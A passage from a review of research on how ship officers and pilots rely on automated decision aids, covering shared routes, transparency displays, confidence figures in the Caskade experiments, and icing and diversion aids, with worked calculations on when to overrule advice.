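The navigators sailed six scenarios with three ships in each, some with shared routes and some without. They reported using the shared routes in all 71 questionnaires from the runs that had them, and in 48 they said they had based a decision on them. At the end of the day in the simulator, 17 of the 24 navigators considered the routes trustworthy most or all of the time. But 14 rated the risk of over-reliance as high or extremely high, and 17 thought it likely that officers would shift from radar and visual checks towards ECDIS.

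The simulator records give a different kind of evidence:

| Measure | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the COLREGs, crossing scenarios | 2 | 8 |
| Breaches, meeting and overtaking scenarios | 0 | 3 |
| Average distance when taking action | 3.6 miles | 4.1 miles |
| Average CPA after the action | 0.9 miles | 1.1 miles |

In total, the navigators breached the rules 11 times with shared routes and twice without. Aylward and colleagues had too little data for a statistical test. If each of the 13 breaches was equally likely in either condition, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 45. That calculation assumes the breaches were independent, which they probably were not, because the three ships in a run were reacting to each other and one ship could take several actions.

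Knowing another ship's route can lead an officer to set aside the rules. In the crossing encounter described at the start, one's own ship must give way to another that would otherwise pass half a mile away in 18 minutes. Suppose the other ship's shared route shows it turning north in 6 minutes. If it does, the ships will never come closer than about 4 miles, and turning away looks like a waste of time. The officer keeps course and speed, having considered whether the two plans conflict instead of who must give way.

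But the other ship may not turn. Its officer may be avoiding another vessel, or may be standing on, as the rules require, because the give-way ship has not acted. If our officer waits 3 minutes past the expected turn before deciding it won't happen, the ships are 3 miles apart with 9 minutes left. The CPA is still half a mile, and our officer now has to make a much larger turn than the easy one that would have been enough at the start.

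The shared routes are also least dependable when there is a risk of collision. A ship that alters course to avoid another leaves the route it has broadcast, and other ships still see the old route until an officer on the ship that turned plans and transmits a new one. Aylward and colleagues can hardly imagine an officer doing this in ordinary traffic.

One of the scenarios, off Dover, was designed around this conflict. No close encounter would develop if all three ships followed their routes, but relying on that might breach the rules. Another, south of the Isle of Wight, showed the benefit of sharing routes. The routes showed all three ships arriving at the same point, a danger that radar predictions did not reveal.

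The researchers counted as a breach any action against the rules within 3.5 miles and 12 minutes of the closest approach, even if the ships had agreed on it by radio. This count does not measure commission errors, because nobody planted a false route and some navigators may have followed correct information to a workable solution that the rules did not allow. The researchers recorded the radio traffic but did not analyse it, so nobody knows how many breaches followed an agreement. No ships collided, and on average they passed slightly farther apart with shared routes. The danger is in encounters where one officer goes by the shared routes and the other by the rules, and each expects something different of the other ship.

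### Showing the reasons for a manoeuvre

The AIM participants also complained that they could not see how the tool reached its suggestions. Researchers call the remedy transparency. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, defines this as disclosing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), by the same researchers, arranges the information in layers that cover what the system has perceived, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do. Written instructions and confidence figures can also make a tool more transparent, but these layers concern the reasons for a particular manoeuvre.

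In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They used 16 traffic situations, with two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency. According to the summary in van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The workload result is encouraging because the extra information might easily have overloaded the navigators, though an experiment of this size could miss a small increase.

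The navigators had to interpret the display, so the experiment tested their understanding. A navigator who understands that the system will hold course because it has classified another ship as giving way can more easily notice if that classification is wrong. But the navigator still has to check it against the radar or the view outside, and a clear display may make that check seem unnecessary.

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) deliberately included poor advice. Seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, supervised an imaginary fleet from shore. When a ship met a difficult situation, the student went to its bridge and had at least a minute before a manoeuvre was due. The screen showed a suggested route without reasons, and the autopilot would follow it unless the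 student intervened. An experienced navigator prepared all eight suggestions and made four of them sub-optimal, though none would have caused a collision.

This design could have measured automation bias, but the paper reports the students' opinions, not how often they rejected the poor suggestions. On average, they rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 out of 100 and their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44. Two students said that no suggestion had been misleading. They seem to have missed the bad advice, although the poor suggestions were only inferior, and a student could see a better manoeuvre without feeling misled.

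The most informative case involved two ships approaching from starboard. The system suggested passing behind the first and then turning to port to stay clear of the second. The students thought the advice was to turn to port and pass ahead of both. They misread the route's purpose even though they could see all of it on the chart, so drawing a route does not make its purpose clear when there is more than one ship to avoid. All seven students wanted a function to fast-forward the situation, and four wanted to know which rules the system had applied.

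*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, tested a display of this kind with students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate how the situation would develop. However, their measured situation awareness did not improve in every respect, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A display that people prefer may therefore leave them less active in the decision, and a satisfaction survey alone would not reveal this.

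### Reasons that favour the advice

A system can also explain why it chose one manoeuvre over another. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built such explanations for a planner that scores each possible manoeuvre by adding up separate costs, including the risk of collision, breaches of the COLREGs, and departures from the planned course and speed. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The explanation then compares the chosen manoeuvre A with an alternative B and names the cost f for which

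f(B) − f(A)

is largest, translated into terms a navigator uses, such as the CPA.

Suppose a tool scores a turn to starboard at 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the planned course and speed, and scores slowing down at 6 and 2. Lower scores are better, so it recommends the turn, with a total of 7 against 8. The navigator reads that the turn gives a larger closest point of approach (CPA), but not that slowing down would keep the ship closer to its plan, even though the two options were nearly equal.

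Leaving out the weaker considerations keeps the text short, which matters on a busy bridge. But the method selects only costs on which the chosen manoeuvre does better, so the explanation can contain only arguments for that manoeuvre. The explanation also relies on the same data as the advice, so a wrong position for another ship would distort both. An officer looking for a reason to reject the advice would learn more from the strongest argument against it, or from the input that would change the result.

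In a study by Jose and colleagues, four experienced officers tried the display in four encounters and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. The researchers found that the explanations helped the officers understand the system's aims, especially with several ships around, but could add to their workload. They suggest showing explanations on demand or only in some situations. The simulated planner was given the other ships' exact positions, so the officers never saw a convincing explanation based on a false position.

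Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025. They argue that transparency can prevent misunderstandings and help operators trust a system to the right degree, and they propose an interface that adjusts its explanations to the operator's mental state. Their search covered autonomous, unmanned and remotely operated ships, so the review offers little evidence about officers on the bridge who can see outside for themselves. The search terms included situation awareness and trust calibration, but not automation bias, complacency or over-reliance. The review is better evidence of what designers hope transparency will do than of whether it leads operators to reject wrong advice.

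An experiment outside shipping did count accepted and rejected advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an automated adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the adviser made its calculations and the outcomes it predicted. With this information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and felt less burdened.

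The paper also cites less reassuring results from earlier research. In two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong but also made them more inclined to agree with advice in general, and most of the benefit came from accepting right advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected wrong advice less often.

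Overall accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose an adviser is right 75 times in 100, and a navigator accepts 80 per cent of its good suggestions and rejects 60 per cent of its bad ones. The navigator makes the right choice 75 times. A new display raises acceptance of good suggestions to 88 per cent and lowers rejection of bad ones to 52 per cent. The navigator now makes the right choice 79 times, which looks like an improvement, but follows 12 bad suggestions instead of 10.

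## A confidence figure beside the advice: the Caskade experiments

A confidence figure can give an officer a reason to doubt a recommended manoeuvre, unlike an explanation that contains only arguments for it. An officer can read "67 per cent" beside a recommended turn in a second and learn that such advice is wrong about one time in three. Researchers at Colorado State University tested such a figure with a simulated collision-avoidance adviser called Caskade. Unlike most of the trials with navigators, their experiments included wrong advice and measured how often people followed it.

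### One ship and a few seconds

In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the participant looks down on two ships on a computer screen and steers one of them. The other may be crossing, overtaking or meeting, and its path may curve or vary at random, which makes it hard to predict. Each trial has the same steps:

1. The participant watches the ships for 16 seconds.
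2. Caskade recommends turning left, turning right or staying on course.
3. The participant has eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a turn of 15° or 30° to either side, or no turn. The ship's speed is fixed.
4. The ships move for another six seconds, during which the participant cannot change course again.
5. The screen shows a score for the miss distance (how close the ships come), efficiency and obedience to the collision rules.

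Caskade gives each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 for each of the same three factors and recommends the turn with the smaller total. Suppose a right turn, which passes behind the other ship as the rules prefer, gets penalties of 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for efficiency and 0 for the rules. A left turn across the other ship's bow gets 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The totals are 1.4 and 1.3, so Caskade recommends the left turn even though it breaks the rules. On some trials, the experimenters made Caskade give wrong advice, which they defined as recommending the turn with the larger total. They told participants that the aid was reliable but not perfect, without saying how often it was right.

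### Telling people that the aid weighs the rules

In the baseline study, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), participants relied on the aid heavily but not totally, and preferred advice that agreed with the rules even when it brought the ships closer together. Pharmer and colleagues suspected that people rejected left turns because they thought the aid had overlooked the rules, so in their Experiment 1 they told 72 psychology students that Caskade took the rules into account. Students who knew this could infer that when Caskade recommended a left turn, the turn's other advantages outweighed breaking the rules.

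The aid gave wrong advice on four of the 32 trials that called for a turn. When its advice was correct, the students followed 82 per cent of the recommendations to turn right and 61 per cent of those to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61 per cent with 48 per cent in the 2020 study and conclude that the instruction made students more willing to follow advice that broke the rules. The students also followed wrong advice less often, 68 per cent of the time compared with 85 per cent in the 2020 study.

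The size of the improvement depends on which baseline is right. Elsewhere in the same paper, Pharmer and colleagues put compliance with left-turn advice in 2020 at 63 per cent, which would mean no improvement. Wickens and colleagues ran two experiments, so the two figures may come from different ones. In the second, the algorithm already included the rules, and the rules influenced participants more strongly, which would fit the lower figure. If so, the explanation was the main change between 2020 and Experiment 1. But the comparison is still between students tested in different studies, who were not randomly assigned to hear the explanation or not.

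Following more left-turn advice might not be an improvement for a mariner. The collision regulations require a give-way ship to avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if circumstances allow. Caskade treats a breach as one of three penalties, and a slightly wider or quicker passage can outweigh it. At sea, the officer on the other ship expects a right turn and may act on that expectation, but the simulated ship never reacts.

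### The same advice with and without a figure

Experiment 2 tested the confidence figure directly. Another 56 students did the same task, and half of them saw a percentage beside each recommendation. The experimenters described it as Caskade's confidence that the manoeuvre was the best one for safety, efficiency and the rules. Both groups knew that the aid considered these three factors. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of the 40 trials, and this time eight of those recommendations were wrong. In the remaining eight trials, it correctly advised staying on course.

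| Measure | Confidence shown | Confidence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct turn advice followed | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Wrong turn advice followed | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Advice to stay on course followed | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Average miss distance when turn advice was correct | 50.0 pixels | 47.8 pixels |
| Trust rating out of 10 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The students who saw the figure followed more of the wrong advice, but chance could easily produce a gap of nine percentage points between groups this small. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from an 8-point decrease to a 26-point increase in the share of wrong advice followed. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit or considerable harm remains possible.

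Pharmer and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For wrong advice it was 0.45, meaning that the results were about twice as likely if the confidence figure had no effect as if it had one. This is weak evidence of no effect, and it applies only to one kind of display, a single number shown with the advice. Pilots have benefited from a different kind, which shows how an aid's confidence changes over time.

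Students in both groups would have made more good decisions by always following the aid. On these averages, those who saw the figure followed about 18.3 of the 24 correct turn recommendations and rejected 3.2 of the eight wrong ones, for 21.4 good decisions out of 32. Those without it made 21.8. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have made 24. The students had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they followed correct recommendations more often than wrong ones, but they rejected too many correct ones to benefit from it.

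This experiment appears in two papers. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) had already reported it in shorter form, without the analysis by difficulty. Experiment 1 had also appeared earlier, in *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021). Counting all three papers separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

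### What the percentages conveyed

The experimenters chose the confidence figures to reflect how hard each problem was. If the two ships would pass well clear without any action, it is fairly obvious which way to turn to widen the gap, but if they would almost collide, turning left and turning right look about equally good. Caskade made more errors and showed lower confidence on the harder problems.

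| Problem | Turn trials | Confidence shown | How often the advice was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 58% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |

The confidence figures put the problems in the right order, and their average of about 72 per cent was close to the aid's overall accuracy of 75 per cent. But they greatly understated how much accuracy differed between problems, covering a range of only 15 points when accuracy varied by 42. Students who took the figures literally would expect about four errors in the 12 hard problems and two in the nine easy ones. Caskade actually made five errors on the hard problems and none on the easy ones. Its perfect record on easy problems was the most useful fact about it, but the display showed a confidence of only 75 to 80 per cent for them.

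People can learn to correct a misleading confidence figure under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly said which colour had the most dots in a one-second animation. The dot counts were equal, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. This confidence varied widely, and participants learned after every trial whether the AI had been right. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten of 50. Even when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent, although 44 per cent of participants in that group never really learned the pattern.

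Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret a stated confidence c with the equation

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w · log[c / (1 − c)],

where v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. The number b measures general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly the person responds to changes in its confidence. At the start of their experiment, the average values were about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. Someone with those values would read Caskade's 67 per cent as a 75 per cent chance of being right, and its 77 per cent as 81. Hard and easy problems would look almost equally safe.

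w would have to be about 2.7 to match Caskade's real accuracy on the hard and moderate problems. Participants in the dot experiment reached that level after 50 trials in which they had nothing else to learn. The Caskade students had 32 turn trials and also had to steer a ship. Their feedback was a score for their own manoeuvre, which did not show whether the opposite turn would have been better. Probably few of them worked out what the percentages meant. A display with a wider range, or the words "never wrong so far on problems like this", might have had a different effect, but Pharmer and colleagues tested neither.

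Even with better calibration, Caskade's confidence figure alone would never have given the students reason to reject its advice, because Caskade was right more than half the time even on hard problems. The figure could help only someone who compared it with their own chance of being right.

### When the officer and the aid disagree

Suppose an officer and an aid choose independently between a left and a right turn, one of which is correct. The aid is right with probability c and the officer with probability h. If they disagree, either the aid is right and the officer wrong, with probability c(1 − h), or the officer is right and the aid wrong, with probability h(1 − c). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the aid is right:

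odds = [c / (1 − c)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)].

Suppose the aid's chance of being right, c, is 0.67 and the officer's, h, is 0.75. When they disagree, the odds that the aid is right are 2.03 ÷ 3, or about 0.68, which is a probability of 40 per cent. The officer should then reject the advice, even though the aid is right two times in three overall. An officer who is right only 60 per cent of the time should accept the same advice, because the aid's chance of being right in a disagreement rises to 58 per cent.

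| Confidence shown | Officer right 60% of the time | Officer right 75% | Officer right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 58% | 40% | 18% |
| 72% | 63% | 46% | 22% |
| 77.5% | 70% | 53% | 28% |

Each cell gives the chance that the aid is right when it and the officer disagree, assuming its stated confidence is accurate. This chance changes by 10 to 13 points between the lowest and highest confidence figures in each column, and by about 40 points across a row. The officer's own ability therefore matters much more than differences in confidence within the range Caskade displayed.

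The table also shows how a badly calibrated figure can do harm. An officer who is right 90 per cent of the time would reject Caskade's advice in every row. But Caskade made no errors on the easy problems, so any disagreement there would be the officer's mistake. On hard problems, an officer who is right 60 per cent of the time would accept the advice because the displayed figure is 67 per cent. The true figure is 58 per cent, which makes the aid's chance of being right in a disagreement just under half, so the officer should narrowly prefer their own choice of turn.

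For two decision-makers, the rule means following whichever is more likely to be right. A result that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 extends it to larger groups. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains, the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each one by log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the voter's chance of being right. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the same weights for choices between two options. Suppose an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time recommends one turn, while an officer who is right 75 per cent of the time and a lookout who is right 60 per cent of the time both favour the other. The odds for the two people multiply to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for the aid, so together they should narrowly overrule it, though neither should do so alone.

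At sea, the officer and the aid are unlikely to make errors independently, but with only two decision-makers, the more accurate one is still the one to follow. Shared errors reduce the cases where only the officer is right and the cases where only the aid is right by the same amount. In the 67-against-75 case, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors lowers the aid's chance of being right in a disagreement from 40 to 37 per cent. With three or more decision-makers, shared errors can change whom to follow. If the lookout only repeats the officer's view, that second vote adds no evidence, and the crew should follow the aid.

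The rule also treats both possible mistakes as equally serious. If one turn risks a collision and the other risks only a few minutes' delay, an officer may sensibly choose the second even when it is less likely to be the best turn.

The harder requirement is that officers know h for the encounter in front of them, rather than for their careers as a whole. In one experiment from her dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) had people search for a hostile ship with an aid they could switch on or off. They found the ship and identified its behaviour in 26 per cent of trials without the aid and 43 per cent with it. Their use of the aid was unrelated to their unaided accuracy, so the people who did worst alone did not tend to use it more. They learned after each trial whether they were right, so they had some evidence of their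 own ability, but they either misjudged it or did not act on it.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tested showing people both the AI's confidence and an estimate of their own chance of being right in each case. In an online experiment, 293 people used personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. They were right 72.1 per cent of the time without help and 72.0 per cent when they saw the AI's confidence. The confidence figure made them agree more with the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the display added the estimate of their own chance of being right, accuracy rose to 75.8 per cent. The improvement over confidence alone fell just short of statistical significance.

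Ma and colleagues estimated each participant's ability by modelling how that person made predictions and testing the model on similar cases with known answers. Nearly a quarter of those who saw the estimate doubted it. A similar estimate for watch officers might use simulator records, but officers could reasonably object to a screen that rates their judgement during a watch, and simulator results would be a poor guide to how they perform at four in the morning.

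### Hard problems and puzzling distances

Students' compliance with Caskade's advice fell from 81 per cent on easy problems to 73 on moderate ones and 64 on hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to depend more on Caskade when the problem was hard. Good judgement explains some of this fall, because all the wrong advice came on the moderate and hard problems. But even when the advice was correct, students followed it less often on hard problems than on moderate ones.

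Pharmer and colleagues think that the students noticed the aid failing on hard problems, lost trust in it and so stopped following it. They also suggest that the students overestimated their own ability. Both explanations are possible, but the students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot show that trust was lower on hard trials. It also had no unaided group, so it cannot show how often the students would have been right alone on each kind of problem. By the decision rule, rejecting an aid that is right 58 per cent of the time is a mistake for someone who would be right 52 per cent of the time alone, but sensible for someone who would be right 65 per cent of the time.

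The fall in compliance may also help explain why the confidence figure had so little effect. The students could see that two ships were heading for nearly the same point and that neither turn was obviously better. The figure was low on those trials, so it may have given them no new information. A confidence figure should be more useful when it reflects something the operator cannot see, such as a weak satellite signal.

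The miss distances on the eight trials with wrong advice are harder to explain. On average, the ships passed about 56 to 58 pixels apart when students followed the wrong advice, but only about 21 pixels apart when they rejected it. Following the wrong advice appears to have been much safer than the students' own choices.

There are three possible explanations. Caskade's "best" turn was the one with the lowest total penalty, so a turn could count as wrong for being inefficient or breaking the rules even if it passed farther from the other ship. Students who rejected the advice may also have turned too little or stayed on course, which on these trials led to a collision. Finally, the published table may contain an error. It gives compliance with wrong advice as 45.9 per cent for left turns and 53.8 per cent for right turns, but the text gives an overall rate of 56.6 per cent, which should fall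 between the two.

If the distances are correct, accepting wrong advice was often fairly safe, and the feedback would have given students little reason to reject such advice the next time. The 60.6 and 51.3 per cent still measure how often each group followed advice that the algorithm scored as worse, but not how often following it led students into danger.

### Trust and compliance

The students who trusted Caskade more also tended to follow its advice more. The correlation between rated trust and compliance was 0.45 in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, it was 0.59 for students who saw the confidence figure and 0.67 for those who did not. Squaring these correlations shows that trust accounted for only 20 to 45 per cent of the variation in compliance.

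Other experiments have found a weaker link. Patton's dissertation also reviews published correlations between trust and what people do with automation. These range from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15, so trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In a later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also found that making an aid more reliable raised trust about twice as much as it raised use.

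Part of the gap probably arises because trust was measured with one question at the end of a session, and such a crude measure lowers correlations. The task may matter too. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted use better when workload was low. That might explain why the correlations were relatively high with Caskade, where students had only one ship to avoid. On a busy bridge, an officer may follow an aid without trusting it much because there is no time to work out an alternative.

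In Experiment 2, the group that saw the confidence figure reported slightly less trust in Caskade but followed slightly more of its wrong advice. Both differences could be due to chance, but a survey alone would have suggested that the figure had made students more cautious.

### Finding a hostile ship

The same research group also tested giving a reason for the advice instead of a confidence figure. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) analysed results from 126 online participants in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. Each participant moved a ship around a screen with six other ships, one of which was either hunting it (closing in) or shadowing it (copying its movements). About a quarter of all the ships' movements were random, so participants had to watch for several moves before they could tell which ship was responding to them. They could make up to 35 moves before naming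 the ship and its behaviour.

After five moves, an aid began to highlight the ship most likely to be hostile. Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining the choice, for example that ship 2 had been shadowing them for 13 of the last 15 moves. The explanation also gave a rough measure of confidence, since 13 out of 15 is much stronger evidence than 8 out of 15.

The aid was right 87 per cent of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from about 50 per cent without it to 75 per cent with it, so they would again have done better by always accepting its choice. When the aid was wrong, participants who saw the reason followed its advice 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who did not, but the difference was not significant. Seeing the reason raised trust slightly, from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but did not change overall compliance or accuracy.

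The participants did seem to read the sentence, pausing for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of six moving ships left them little capacity to use it. They also note that participants who picked the right ship identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time with or without the sentence, so it mostly told them something they could see for themselves once the aid had pointed to a ship. The sentence was also of limited use for catching errors, because the aid derived it from the same count of moves that had produced the wrong choice.

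Information that can contradict the aid may be more useful. Short asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether to close a school because of forecast snow. Some saw both the forecast and the data behind it. The data seemed to help most when the forecasts were less reliable, though this was a trend and not a firm finding. In the second experiment, the forecasting algorithm made mistakes, so the data could show that a forecast was wrong. Neither Caskade's percentage nor the sentence about the hostile ship allowed such a check.

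In the last two trials, Patton and colleagues removed the aid, and accuracy fell below its starting level. Participants had evidently not learned much about the task while using the aid, which is different from losing a skill over years.

### From students at home to officers on watch

Nobody in these experiments was a mariner. The Caskade students took part on their own computers for course credit, had learned the rules minutes earlier and had only one ship to avoid. An experienced officer would probably be more accurate, and so should reject low-confidence advice more often. Officers may also be better at judging which encounters they find difficult. But they might be less willing than students to accept an unusual manoeuvre, however high the confidence figure, because they would have to justify it after an accident. We therefore can't say whether a confidence figure would help officers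 more or less than it helped students.

Officers would also find it harder to learn what the figure means. A student gets a score within seconds, but an officer who rejects a recommended turn never finds out how it would have gone, and one who accepts it and passes safely does not know whether the other turn would have been better. Someone would therefore have to check the figure before the aid goes to sea. To distinguish an aid that is right 67 per cent of the time from one that is right 58 per cent, they would need about 110 encounters in which experts agreed on the correct manoeuvre. They would need a similar number for each level of confidence on the display.

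## Pilots shown changing confidence or asked to think first

The confidence figure beside Caskade's advice made no measurable difference to students steering a simulated ship. A confidence reading that changed over time did help professional pilots handle ice on a simulated aircraft, and details of their task may explain the difference. In other cockpit research, pilots worked on a problem before they saw a recommendation. Both measures could also be used on a ship's bridge, although most of the evidence for them comes from aircraft.

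### Ice on the wing or the tail

Ice can cause an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, to stall (suddenly lose lift). The pilot has to work out which has stalled because the remedies are nearly opposite. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps.

Most pilots look for ice by eye, but they often can't see the tail. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report a survey in which 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by sight. Only 6 per cent of the pilots who received the survey answered it, so the exact figure is unreliable, but an aid that senses ice on the tail would still give many pilots information they lack.

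Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two ways of presenting information about icing to 27 commercial pilots. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, which showed what to do about it, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The information was right 70 per cent of the time.

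Correct information helped pilots with either display, but wrong information left them worse off than having no aid. Wrong information did the most harm with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, report stall rates of 30 per cent without an aid, 18 per cent with correct information and 89 per cent with wrong information.

If those figures hold for all the approaches, the aid did more harm than good. Pilots using it would have stalled

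0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 ≈ 39 per cent of the time,

compared with 30 per cent without it. The aid would have had to be right about 83 per cent of the time to break even. This is a rough estimate. The published figure for wrong information is 88.89 per cent, exactly eight in nine, so it may come from a small number of approaches. Pilots might also have treated a more accurate aid differently.

Bragg and colleagues suggest choosing the display to fit the situation. A command display may be better when the pilot has to act at once, even if the display is sometimes wrong. A status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

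On a ship, "crossing from starboard, closest approach 0.5 miles in 18 minutes" is status information, and "turn 30° to starboard" is a command. Bragg and colleagues' advice clearly favours the status display when the closest approach is 18 minutes away. It doesn't settle what to show two minutes before a collision, when the officer has to act at once and a wrong turn could sink the ship.

### A confidence reading that changes

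A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70 per cent of the time can't tell whether to believe it at a given moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a continually updated reading of the aid's confidence would help. They gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and help them respond. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

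The pilots with the updated reading had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The two groups differed in the information they had, so this is good evidence that the reading helped. How it helped is less clear. Those pilots may have rejected more bad advice at the start, or noticed sooner that they had chosen wrongly.

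A reading that varies from case to case can in principle improve the first choice, but only if it sometimes falls below the pilot's own chance of being right. For example, an aid might be right 95 per cent of the time in half of all cases and 45 per cent in the other half, while the pilot is right 60 per cent of the time in both. A pilot who knows only the aid's average accuracy of 70 per cent should always follow it, and will be right 70 per cent of the time. A pilot who can tell the cases apart should follow the aid only in the first half, and will be right 77.5 per cent of the time. Caskade's figure varied too little to help much in this way.

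Other features of the icing task may explain why the reading worked there and not with Caskade. The users were instructor pilots, who had enough experience to form a second opinion. Their expertise can't explain the difference between the two groups of pilots, but it may explain why they could use a reading that students could not. The aid also measured ice on the tail, which the pilots couldn't see, whereas Caskade's figure reflected a difficulty that the students could see.

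A trend also contains information that a single number lacks. A confidence of 70 per cent means something different if it has been steady for five minutes than if it was 95 per cent a minute ago. The drop suggests that something has changed and that a decision made before it may need another look.

Finally, the pilots could feel from the aircraft itself when they had chosen the wrong remedy, because the simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that ice causes. Each approach also ended with a clear result. The Caskade students, by contrast, had one chance to turn and then had to wait for their score.

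### Undoing a wrong turn at sea

Officers on a ship's bridge are expert users, and a display there could show how a system's confidence changes over time. Its confidence in another ship's course should rise as radar echoes accumulate, then fall when that ship starts to turn. But officers get no physical feedback about collision risk, because a ship on a collision course feels no different from one on a safe course.

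The nearest substitute is the other ship's compass bearing. In the crossing encounter worked through earlier, that bearing starts at 048°, and a turn to starboard is correct. This table shows what happens if the other ship holds its course and speed and one's own ship turns instantly.

| Action at the start | Bearing after six minutes | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 046° | 0.5 miles |
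| Turn 30° to starboard | 038° | 1.7 miles |
| Turn 30° to port | 050° | 0.5 miles |

The bearing moves 10° in six minutes after the correct turn but hardly moves after the wrong one. A nearly steady bearing is the traditional sign of a collision course. The distance at closest approach is a poor guide to the mistake because it stays at about half a mile after the port turn, even though one's own ship now crosses ahead of the other instead of passing behind.

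An officer who notices the mistake can still correct it. If the ship returns to a heading of 030° after six minutes, the two ships will pass about 1.2 miles apart, or about 0.7 miles if the officer waits twelve minutes. The slow pace of the encounter gives officers more chances to undo a bad decision than the pilots had. But they have to look for the evidence, and an officer who has just accepted a recommendation may turn to another task. The other ship may also have reacted to the first turn by then, which would make turning back riskier than these figures suggest.

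### Finished recommendations and continuous support

The icing displays gave pilots information once a problem had begun. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked whether an aid would do better to help pilots think before anything goes wrong. They studied diversions, in which a crew must choose another airport because it can't reach the planned one. Often no single choice is right, just as several manoeuvres may be acceptable when ships meet at sea.

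The participants were 32 airline pilots with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each used one of four versions of a tablet display, which listed nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance. The first version had no AI. The second recommended up to three airports when an emergency began. The third ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems at nearby airports but never recommended an airport, which Zhang and colleagues call continuous support. The fourth gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

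Every pilot faced the same three emergencies: an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, a passenger's heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the closure of Hamburg airport an hour before landing. In the Hamburg case, the AI recommended Hanover, which seemed sensible except that many other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the system did not factor in traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant for choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic.

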